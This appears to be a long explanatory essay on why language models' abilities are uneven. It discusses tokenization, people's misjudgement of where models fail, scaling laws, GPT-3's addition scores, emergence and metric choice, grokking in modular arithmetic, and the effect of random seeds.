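Developers also train models by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The method works best when a program can detect success, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running code to see if it works. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they solve it.

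Karpathy thinks this explains why models are strongest in mathematics and coding. It could also explain some of the unevenness within coding. He finds that models write code that works but is often bloated and awkward, and that they could not simplify a short program of his even when he asked repeatedly. It is easy to test automatically whether code works, but harder to test whether it is elegant.

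Language models have been unreliable at sums and at counting the letters in a word, even though a one-line program can check either, so automatic checking can't be the whole explanation. Karpathy therefore adds that developers must also care enough about a task to train the model on it. Companies have more reason to train models to code than to count letters, because customers will pay for code.

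With this condition, the account can explain almost any profile after the fact. Whether a model is good or bad at a task, we can attribute the result to how much its developers cared about that task. Outsiders can rarely check, because companies seldom publish what they trained a model on. A better test would be to record which tasks developers add to training and use that record to predict where the next model will improve. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers could calculate the jaggedness index at different stages of training to see whether reinforcement learning makes models more uneven, but they do not report any measurements.

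Some unevenness comes from the way a model receives text. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, and the model receives only a number identifying each one. If the tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model gets three numbers that don't show the letters. To count the r's, it must have learned how each token is spelled, for example from text in which people spell words out. A person who can see the letters has a much easier task.

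Tokens can make addition harder too. Some tokenizers group digits in threes from the left, so that 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 89012 becomes 890 and 12. To add the last digits of these two numbers, the model has to combine the token 7 with the 2 in the token 12. People adding on paper avoid this problem by lining up the columns.

A tester can check whether tokenization caused a letter-counting failure by putting spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model then counts correctly, tokenization was probably at least part of the cause. It is an unlikely explanation for many other failures, such as GPT-4.1's trouble with "left" and "right" in Jiang and Zhai's ordering problems.

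### How people generalise from one answer

Unevenness would do less harm if people could tell where a model was weak. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these judgements in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* In an online survey, participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers use the term "human generalization function" for how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another.

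The survey used 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from school subjects and law to logic puzzles. With most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, since a model's answer to a question about a television comedy, for example, is little guide to its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT to find pairs likely to change people's minds, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 judgements.

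People generalised in fairly predictable ways. The researchers used BERT to predict which pairs of questions, from a set it had not seen, would make people revise their estimate. Given one pair that did and one that did not, BERT assigned the higher probability to the right pair 81% of the time. A simpler method, which used only whether the model's first answer was correct, did so 60% of the time.

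Wrong answers influenced people's estimates more than right ones. BERT predicted an average probability of 46% that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. For example, people would probably not change their estimate for a hard chemistry question after seeing a model answer an easy question about colour correctly, but they might if it got the easy question wrong. One participant explained a change by saying the model "had a problem with an easy question".

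Judging ability by failures on easy questions is sensible for people but less reliable for a jagged model, which may fail at easy tasks and still succeed at hard ones. A person who can't answer an easy question will probably fail a hard one, though we learn little when they answer the easy one correctly.

The researchers also found cases where a model's success misled people. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly answered an economics question about how much people spend when their income rises. Participants who saw this became more confident that it could work out a short sum with negative numbers, but it got the sum wrong. The model also kept track of which positions three football teammates played after they swapped places, then failed a question so similar that even a cautious user would have expected it to succeed.

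A smaller survey compared predictions about models with predictions about people, using only school chemistry questions and puzzles about putting three objects in order. Participants knew that some answers came from AI systems and others from people, but not which. When they were confident that an answer would be correct, or confident that it would be wrong, they were right more often if the answer came from a person. This is what we would expect if people apply what they know about each other to machines. But the human answers came from only 15 people, and two kinds of question are too few to support a general conclusion.

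### When a stronger model does worse

A better model can give worse results when people choose what to use it for. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who tries the weaker model discovers its limits and uses it only for arithmetic. A user who sees the stronger model solve a multivariable calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

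Suppose each user has 100 questions of each kind, and a correct answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer loses 10. The weaker model earns 100 points on arithmetic. The stronger one earns 200 on arithmetic and multivariable calculus but loses 1,000 on single-variable calculus, where its user wrongly trusts it and each mistake carries a large penalty. Its total is −800. If a wrong answer lost only half a point, the stronger model would earn 150 and be the better choice.

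To see if this happens with real models, the researchers compared people's predictions, as BERT modelled them, with the answers of eight language models. If people gave a model an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, it scored 0.8 if it did and 0.2 if it didn't. They then gave wrong answers more weight to represent a cautious user. The table shows the results for three of the models. Each column represents a user who relies on a model only if the estimated chance of a correct answer is above the column's threshold. A higher score means that people's predictions fitted the model better.

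| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at 50% and 90%, but the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. Participants didn't know which model they were judging, so GPT-4's name can't have caused this. More likely, people see more correct answers from a stronger model, and each one raises their confidence in its other answers, including the wrong ones.

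The effect is smaller than the change in ranking suggests. At 99%, wrong answers have 99 times the weight of correct ones, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people trusted the wrong answers. Scores of about 0.38 to 0.39 imply that people gave these answers a little over a 60% chance of being correct, whichever model they came from. GPT-4's figure was only one or two percentage points higher than Alpaca's. The researchers used 500 sampled pairs of questions and their table gives no margin of error, so this difference could be due to chance.

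The score also doesn't reflect how many mistakes each model makes, because the researchers divided it by the highest total the model could have earned. If GPT-4 made half as many mistakes as Alpaca on the same questions, people would trust far fewer wrong answers from GPT-4, despite trusting each one slightly more. The study is good evidence that people misjudge which questions a model will get wrong, but weaker evidence that a cautious user would have been better off with Alpaca.

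The survey dates from 2024 or earlier, and each participant saw only one answer before making a prediction. People who use a model every day see many more answers, and Vafa and colleagues expect these users' judgements to change as they learn what models can do.

### The cost of not knowing where a model is weak

An experiment with management consultants popularised the word "jagged". According to Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that seemed similar. Morris and colleagues add that how difficult a task seemed to people was not a good guide to whether AI could do it. Models have changed so much since then that the experiment is no longer a good guide to which tasks AI can do, but it is still useful evidence about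 users. A consultant who recognised a bad answer could have ignored it and lost only a little time, so the worse results suggest that some consultants relied on answers they should have rejected.

Average results can hide losses of this kind. Gans cites a study of customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity on average, but the effect varied widely across workers and problems. An employer who knew only the average would not know where the assistant helped.

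Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, built a mathematical model to explain why averages mislead. He compares what an AI system knows to the pylons of a bridge, which is firm near a pylon and sags in the middle of a long span. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans. The average span they experience is therefore (0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 8), or 6.8 metres. If they feel safe only on spans of up to 6 metres, the 5-metre average suggests that the bridge is safe when most of the walk is not. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

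In the full model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The system has the correct answers at some points and estimates the answers in between. The correct answer varies randomly along the line, and the variance of the difference between two tasks' answers equals the distance between the tasks. If the system has the answers at a and b, its best estimate at x lies on the straight line between them, and the expected squared error is (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a). This error is zero at a and b and largest halfway between them. Its average over the gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

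Gans assumes that the known points are scattered at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. The average gap is then 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap with an average length of 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. The expected squared error for that task is 1/(3λ), twice what it would be in a gap of average length.

A user who can't tell where the system is accurate has to accept all of its answers or none. Let q be the squared error at which an answer becomes no better than doing without the system. This user should rely on the system only if its average squared error, 1/(3λ), is at most q. When mistakes do serious harm, q is small, and even a system with a low average error may not be worth using.

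A user who can see where the known points are does better, because they can use the system near those points and avoid it elsewhere. When q is 1/(3λ), a user who accepts every answer gains nothing on average. By Gans's formula, a user of the same system who knows the expected error of each answer gains about 34% of the value of a perfect answer.

Gans also argues that scaling does not remove jaggedness. If the bridge has twice as many pylons, its spans shrink to 1 metre and 4 metres, but people still spend 80% of the walk on the longer ones. In the full model, a larger λ shortens the average gap but does not make the gaps more equal. A benchmark average could therefore improve a lot while users still encountered surprising failures.

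This conclusion depends on scaling adding knowledge at random, but developers can also look for weaknesses and fix them. If engineers added one pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span, the spans would be 2, 4 and 4 metres long, and the average span under a walker's feet would fall from 6.8 to 3.6 metres. Doubling the number of pylons everywhere would lower it to 3.4 metres but would take twice as many new pylons. Gans treats evening out the gaps as a separate kind of improvement, but a company that trains a larger model will often even out the gaps at the same time, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each change contributed.

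The model also assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly along the line. In practice, people may ask most often about the subjects they also write about most often, which will be common in the training data. A person who spent 80% of their time on the 2-metre spans would experience an average span of only 3.2 metres, less than the engineer's average of 5. A user with common questions might therefore find the system more reliable than a benchmark suggests. The inspection paradox better describes the experience of someone with unusual questions.

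Users can learn where a system works by trying it, but Gans shows that this can be slow when tasks differ in many ways, because each answer provides information only about similar tasks. Learning is harder still if users misjudge which tasks are similar. For example, Llama-2 70B answered one question about swapping football positions correctly and another incorrectly, though people would ordinarily group the two questions together.

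## Performance across models of increasing size

A model that gets 9% of five-digit sums right is too inaccurate to use as a calculator, but people may still expect from its score that a larger model will add properly. To test this expectation, researchers compare models of several sizes and extend the trend. This works well for predicting a model's average error on text, but much less well for predicting its success at particular tasks.

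### Scaling laws

When a model predicts the next token, its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 0.11 if p was 0.9. The average loss over a large body of text falls along a regular curve, called a scaling law, as models get larger and train on more data.

A common formula for a model's loss, L, is L = L∞ + (C₀/C)^β, where C is the amount of computation used in training and C₀ and β are constants. L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computation the developers used, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what someone will write next. The avoidable loss, L − L∞, shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in C. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) gives such curves for images and other kinds of data. For pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, β was 0.19, so ten times as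 much computation removed about 35% of the avoidable loss. For pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, β was 0.10, so the reduction was about 21%.

Developers can estimate a large model's loss before training it, but the estimate provides little information about how well the model will add, because sums make up a tiny part of most text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum. If the model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, it goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, but its average loss falls by only about 0.000002.

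Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that two models can also have the same average loss but make their errors in different places. This matters most when the models learned from different data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to capability across model sizes and designs, as long as the training data stay the same. If a developer adds chess games to the training text, for example, the model may become much better at chess while its loss on ordinary text hardly changes.

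When the data stay the same, loss can be a better guide to performance than size. For the 2020 paper on scaling laws, researchers trained models of several sizes on mathematics problems up to a certain difficulty and tested them on harder ones. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but models of different sizes with equal training loss did about equally well. Size seemed to help with the harder problems only because it made the models better at the training problems.

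### GPT-3's addition scores

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) provided the best-known early evidence on how arithmetic performance changes with model size. It tested eight versions of GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on 2,000 random problems of each type and counted only exactly correct answers.

The table gives the largest version's addition scores, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with several. The scores come from the original paper and from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022). The last column gives the calculated score of a hypothetical method that adds every column of digits correctly but never carries.

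| Digits | No examples | Several examples | Method that never carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 100% | 55% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 80.2% | 30% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 25.5% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.65% | 9.3% | 9% |

The calculation assumes that every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely. Two digits then add up to 9 or less 55% of the time, so the method gets 55% of two-digit sums right. Each further digit multiplies its score by 0.55.

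The smaller versions did much worse, even with examples. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit problems. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition scores of 1% for a version with about 6 billion parameters, 8% for the 13-billion version and 80% for the 175-billion version.

GPT-3's developers gave two reasons to think that the largest version was calculating. They searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems, written either as "a + b =" or as "a plus b", and found only 17. They also saw that it often failed to carry a 1, which suggested to them that it was attempting the calculation rather than looking up the answer in a memorised table.

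The search is good evidence against the simplest kind of memorisation, although it would have missed sums written in other ways, such as in columns. The carrying errors are more ambiguous, because a model that had memorised only single-digit sums and applied them column by column would also make them. But such a model would get only about 30% of three-digit sums right, so GPT-3, which got 80% right, must have carried correctly in many of them.

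GPT-3 scored no better on five-digit sums than a hypothetical method that never carries, but it could still have carried in some sums and made other mistakes elsewhere. A tester could check by scoring the sums that need a carry separately from those that don't.

Other studies also suggest that the ability was narrow. In a case study in *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021), GPT-3 added numbers up to 1,000 perfectly, but got only particular sums right beyond that. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), language models' accuracy at arithmetic is highly correlated with how often the numbers appear in text. The developers' search for whole sums could not have detected this, because a model can be familiar with the numbers without having seen the sum. The survey also notes that the tokenizer splits large numbers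 unpredictably, and this auxiliary factor may explain some of the failures.

In 2020, the scores supported the claim that GPT-3 had a partly general method for short sums, but not that it could add in general or that a larger model would be able to. High accuracy on short sums may not carry over to longer ones. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) reports that a model called DeBERTa, trained on sums of one to five digits, got nearly 100% right at those lengths and 0% at longer ones.

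GPT-3's scores were also a poor guide to how large a model has to be to add reliably. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that LLaMA 3 8B, a Meta model less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size, got 100% on a test of simple addition, although GPT-3's results alone might have suggested that a model with 8 billion parameters could not add even short numbers reliably. Newer models differ from GPT-3 in their training data and tokenizers as well as their size, and a trend within one family of models doesn't show what those changes will do.

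### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Three-digit addition became a standard example of emergence, a term that Jason Wei and colleagues popularised in 2022. They defined emergent abilities as those that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and concluded that simply extrapolating from smaller models' results could not predict them. In practice, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, researchers look for a score that stays at the level of random guessing until a certain scale and then rises well above it.

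The conclusion about prediction doesn't follow from the rest of the definition. A score can stay near zero while something else about the models improves steadily, and someone who measured that instead might be able to predict the later success. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this objection in 2023, arguing that many apparent jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score.

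If a model gets each digit right with probability p on a sum with a five-digit answer, and its errors on different digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. This is its chance of earning credit on a test that requires every digit to be right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
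| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% |

The model gains only half as many digits between the last two rows as between the first two, but its score rises by 44 percentage points rather than 30. A tester who saw only whole answers would think progress was speeding up.

The same reasoning makes GPT-3's scores on three-digit arithmetic much less surprising. If every answer had four digits and the errors were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that the three versions got about 32%, 53% and 95% of individual digits right. The middle version was also only about twice the size of the smallest, while the largest was more than 13 times the size of the middle one. Accuracy per digit would have risen by about 19 percentage points for each doubling in size up to the middle version and by 11 points per doubling after that, so there is no sign of a jump.

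These figures assume that errors in different digits are independent. If a model instead got either every digit right or every digit wrong, 50% accuracy per digit would give 50% accuracy on whole answers, not 3%. *Modular Arithmetic* found that LLaMA 3 and three similar models seemed to process each digit position separately, which provides some support for independence. But carrying links neighbouring digits, and a tokenizer that puts three digits in one token may cause all three to be wrong together. The only way to be sure is to score the digits directly.

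### What remains after a change of metric

A smoother metric doesn't change what the model can do for its users. Someone who needs the total of a bill gains nothing when the model goes from two correct digits to four, because the total is still wrong. For that person, the ability does appear late and fairly quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies that researchers might have predicted this if they had chosen the right metric in advance and known the shape its curve would take.

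A smooth curve can also reflect a series of different methods rather than one that gradually improves. The 2020 paper on scaling laws describes how models in the GPT-3 family answered "What is 6 times 4?" The smallest models gave some probability to small numbers near those in the question. Somewhat larger ones favoured multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest confidently chose 24. The loss on the right answer improved smoothly throughout, although the models' answers suggest at least three different methods.

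The same models also had to name the first and second presidents of the United States. Middle-sized models favoured presidents' names, but gave most of their probability to George Washington for both questions. A tester who asked only about the first president would have thought the models understood the question.

Some jumps remain on continuous metrics too. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that models did no better than random guessing on certain tasks until their training loss fell below a threshold, then began to improve. This also happened with continuous metrics, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it. *Small-Scale Experiments* similarly concludes from Du's work and a later study that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but don't eliminate it.

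A continuous metric can stay flat as models improve if a task requires a skill that is useless without another. Suppose a multiple-choice question with four options requires a model to find two numbers in a passage and compare them. A model that can find the numbers but not compare them can't tell which option is right, so it still gives the right one a probability of about 25%. Getting better at finding the numbers won't affect its score until it also learns to compare them.

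Once researchers know the loss threshold for a task, they can use a scaling law to estimate how large a model must be to reach it. But they find the threshold by training models that cross it. Until then, a flat score could mean that the threshold is close, far away or nonexistent. Researchers have therefore tried to get earlier signs in other ways, such as giving small models extra training on the task.

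Some of the improvement may also come from larger models being better at using examples in the prompt. Krakauer and colleagues mention an argument that this is why larger models seem to gain new abilities. GPT-3's results partly fit this argument. Examples raised its score on three-digit addition from 34% to 80%, so much of its apparent skill at adding depended on recognising the task. However, the largest version with no examples still did better than all the smaller versions with examples.

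Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks that disputes about metrics and thresholds overlook what makes an ability emergent, which is that it arises from the interaction of a huge number of simple parts and nobody can work it out by studying the parts separately. Havlík compares neural networks to the weather, and cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect training as much as choosing new values for all of them.

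This may be a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't imply that scores are unpredictable. Average temperatures are much easier to forecast than the weather on a given day. Similarly, two networks can end up with very different weights and still have nearly the same loss, which is why scaling laws work. Experiments are needed to determine whether success on a task is predictable, like the loss, or unpredictable, like a single weight.

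### How often performance follows a trend

Extending a trend can overestimate or underestimate a later model's performance. Suppose that models use the imaginary method that never carries. As they get better at adding single columns, their scores on five-digit sums might climb steadily from 1% to 9%. Extending that line would predict much higher scores, but the scores would stop at about 9% unless a model learned to carry.

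A forecast can be too low if performance falls before it rises, a pattern researchers call U-shaped scaling. Suppose the options in the problem about Oliver's kiwis are 190, the right answer, and 185, which comes from subtracting the five smaller kiwis. A very small model guesses and gets half of such problems right. A larger one has learned that numbers in school problems usually matter, so it subtracts and does worse than chance. A still larger one correctly includes the small kiwis in the total. A researcher who had results from only the first two models would have predicted that the third would do even worse.

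Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, measured how common such irregularities are. They checked whether performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed y = a·exp(c·x) + b, where y is performance, x is the loss, and a, b and c are constants. When it does, researchers can fit the curve to small models and extend it to larger ones. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably in this way. On the others, performance worsened as loss improved, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly in an S-shaped curve.

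The tasks outside the 39% could still be predictable in principle. An S-shaped curve can be quite predictable once the rise has begun, and a task may seem to have no trend because the models tested are too similar. Lourie and colleagues found that BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend across models with a narrow range of losses but did show one across a wider range. The 46 tasks behind the 39% figure are also not a random sample of what people want models to do.

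Small changes in an experiment also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, performance changed direction in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models and a different number of answer options. When researchers compared two collections of training text, which one seemed to produce better results on a reading test depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or on code. A trend found in one laboratory may therefore not hold in another, even for a task with the same name.

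Hu and colleagues, including all three researchers from that study, later tried to predict performance without choosing a formula in advance. They trained a small neural network on 9,504 records of how language models' accuracy changed during training. The network then predicted the rest of a new training run from the first 20%. Its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though the researchers had given the curve the correct future losses.

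The curve's errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. Anyone who judged the curve by its accuracy on familiar models would therefore have trusted it too much when applying it to a new design.

The new method's accuracy also depended on the task. On HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, the average error was 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for always guessing the task's average score. On BoolQ, the errors were 5.3 and 7.0, so the network was only slightly better than a constant guess.

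A version of the network given only earlier accuracy predicted HellaSwag accuracy with an error of 0.9 points, compared with 1.8 points for a version also given the average loss. Past accuracy on a task can thus be a better guide than a general measure of progress. But the network was always given the beginning of the run it was predicting, and it is harder to predict the performance of a larger model that nobody has started to train.

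### Predicting from existing models

Few researchers can afford to train a series of large models. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which use the published scores of models others have trained. Like the approach Kearns criticised, the method reduces many benchmark scores to a few measures of capability. It then estimates how each measure rises with training computation within a family of models, and how success on a new task depends on these measures. Because the method allows families to differ in how efficiently they turn computation into capability, it can combine models from different companies.

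Suppose the logarithm of a model's odds of success on a task is 2(S − 3), where S is a single measure of its capability. Models with S at 0.5 and 1 would succeed 0.7% and 1.8% of the time. If the next model's S is 3.5, it would succeed 73% of the time. This seemingly sudden jump would be predictable from the weaker models' scores.

However, a different formula fits the weaker models almost as well. If the logarithm of the odds is S − 5, these models would succeed 1.1% and 1.8% of the time, and a test with a few hundred questions could not reliably distinguish these results from the others. For the next model, this formula predicts a success rate of only 18%. Researchers can tell which formula is right only once some models are in the steep part of the curve, when the ability has already begun to appear.

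Using many existing models helps because some may fall in size gaps like the one between GPT-3's two largest versions, but it also mixes models that were trained differently. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes a finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that extra training on test tasks can make performance look more predictable while making it harder to separate the effects of computation and time. A researcher may then attribute an improvement to extra computation when it came from training on the test tasks, and the forecast would fail for a larger model without that training.

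### The calculator

Even if we correctly forecast that a model will add perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether it can reason. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell address this by distinguishing emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. They start with how physicists use the term "emergence", where a system with many parts can have a much simpler description at a higher level. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and mass to predict how it flows, without tracking every molecule.

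They count a jump in a model's score as emergence only if the network has also formed a new, simpler internal organisation that explains the success. They point out that a computer program may fail until its last part is in place and then suddenly work, although nothing has emerged. Emergent intelligence, in their view, also requires the system to use such simplified descriptions to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy, as people did when they applied the inverse-square law to both gravity and electricity.

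Their example of capability without intelligence is a calculator. It adds correctly every time, within the limits of its display, and would outperform any person on a test of long sums. But its engineers built in each function separately, and it can't detect similarities between functions or change its rules to deal with a new problem.

The calculator is a clear counterexample to the idea that mastering a basic task shows general intelligence. But it doesn't test the whole distinction, because its capability was designed rather than emergent. A better test would be a network that trained only on sums and learned a general method for addition. Its capability would be emergent, but it still couldn't do anything else.

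The calculator also creates a difficulty for Krakauer and colleagues' claim that intelligence involves doing more with less, including less energy. A pocket calculator is efficient, since it adds with a few compact rules and very little power, but it can't reuse those rules. A tester could look for this kind of reuse in a language model by explaining a new kind of addition, in which people carry at 8 instead of 10, and seeing whether the model adapts. An ordinary calculator would keep carrying at 10. A model might fail because its training contained mostly ordinary sums, or succeed because it has seen arithmetic in base 8, so the tester would need to try several unfamiliar rules.

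Krakauer and colleagues see little reason to expect intelligence from language models, since developers have trained them for capability on one benchmark after another. This argument is weak because a system can learn more than its developers aimed for.

### From a low score to the next model

A low score can support a forecast only if it is above chance. GPT-3's 9.3% on five-digit sums clearly was, since random guesses would almost never give the exact answer. A score of 27% on 100 questions with four options could easily come from guessing, which would give 25% on average and often a few points more. If a score is at chance, the trend provides no basis for predicting either success or continued failure.

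An above-chance score shows that the model has some method that works on some of the problems. To predict the next model's score, we also have to assume how that method will change. If every answer in the 9.3% example has five digits and the errors are independent, the model gets each digit right about 62% of the time. Doubling the odds of getting a digit right would then raise the score on whole answers to about 27%, and multiplying the odds by five would raise it to about 56%. But if the 9.3% came from a method that never carries, the next model may use the same method and stay at about 9%.

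All three forecasts start from the same score. Results from several smaller models can help to choose between the first two, because they show how fast accuracy per digit has been rising. This works only if the next model has similar training data, gets the same kind of prompt, and does not learn a new method. Networks sometimes learn one suddenly during training.

The forecast of no progress depends on which sums the model gets right. If nearly all of them need no carrying, the model could already be close to the limit of its method, so it would be a mistake to extend the trend in its overall score. If the model gets a fair share of the sums with carries right, and that share has grown from one model to the next, there is much better reason to expect the next model to improve. This evidence covers only five-digit sums, though, and forecasters would need to make the same comparison with longer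 numbers before predicting that the model would add numbers of any size.

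## Training curves and the mechanisms they produce

A comparison of finished models, such as the eight versions of GPT-3, shows each model as a single point. Each model started from its own random weights, so a large model that succeeds where a small one failed did not develop from the small one. A learning curve plots the performance of one network against the amount of training it has had, so every point shows the same network at a different stage. If its score jumps, researchers can go back to copies saved before the jump and look for the beginnings of whatever caused it.

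### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks sometimes get every training example right, do badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly get those right too. They called this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training sums), test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

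The researchers then took the trained network apart and concluded that it adds by rotation:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the angle for a is 2πka/113, and the network represents it by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A full turn leads back to the start, so sums above 113 need no special treatment.
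3. For every possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. The cosine is 1, its highest value, when c is correct.
4. It adds up these cosines for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and favours the answer with the highest total.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14 alone, an answer that was wrong by 8 would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

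Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its loss much worse, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons (units that each output a single number) in its main processing layer with the formulas their account implied, and accuracy did not change. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on modular arithmetic in invented languages, where a few frequencies were necessary and sufficient for success.

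### What happened before the jump

Once the researchers knew the final method, they looked for traces of it in earlier copies of the network, using two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the five frequencies, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when they remove those frequencies, so it rises as the network relies more on the rotation method and less on memorised answers.

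| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network memorised the training sums in the first stage and built the rotation method in the second. Test performance jumped only in the third stage, when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the new method.

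The network had memorised its training sums at epoch 1,400 and could calculate them at epoch 14,000, but its score on them was the same at both points, and nearly perfect. Only testing it on new sums could have shown the difference. Even that test would have shown very little during the 8,000 epochs between the first and third stages, because test loss stayed flat while the method was forming. Test loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring alone does not explain the jump.

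The network changed methods because of weight decay, a setting that shrinks all of a network's parameters slightly at every training step. The rotation method gets the training sums right with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked this task. With enough training sums, training and test loss fell together, without a delay.

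*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI systems work internally, describes a later account of grokking by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising mechanism competes with a general one. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had learned to generalise could also lose that ability, and their experiments confirmed it. An ability that appears on a learning curve may therefore disappear if the training conditions change.

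Grokking gives us no reason to expect success from any particular network whose test scores are flat. The review points out that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. At epoch 5,000, nobody would have known which five frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when a jump will happen. A network trained without weight decay could have had the same flat test score without forming a general method.

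*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as one from rote memorisation to principled understanding. This description is well supported for the 12,769 sums, since the network solved the 70% it had not seen and we know how it did so. But the network cannot take 114 as an input or use a different modulus, so its method is general only within a very small family of tasks.

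### Training the same network again

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Large models are so expensive to train that developers usually train only one at each size. If another seed would have produced a different result, it is a mistake to treat that one model as typical of its size.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds at each size. To make longer sums easier to learn, they gave the networks hints that marked matching digits and had them write each answer backwards.

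At many sizes, the networks did either well or badly on the longer sums, with few in between. The share that did well grew fairly gradually with size, but the most common score jumped from low to high once most runs succeeded. A researcher who trained one network at each size could therefore have seen either a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

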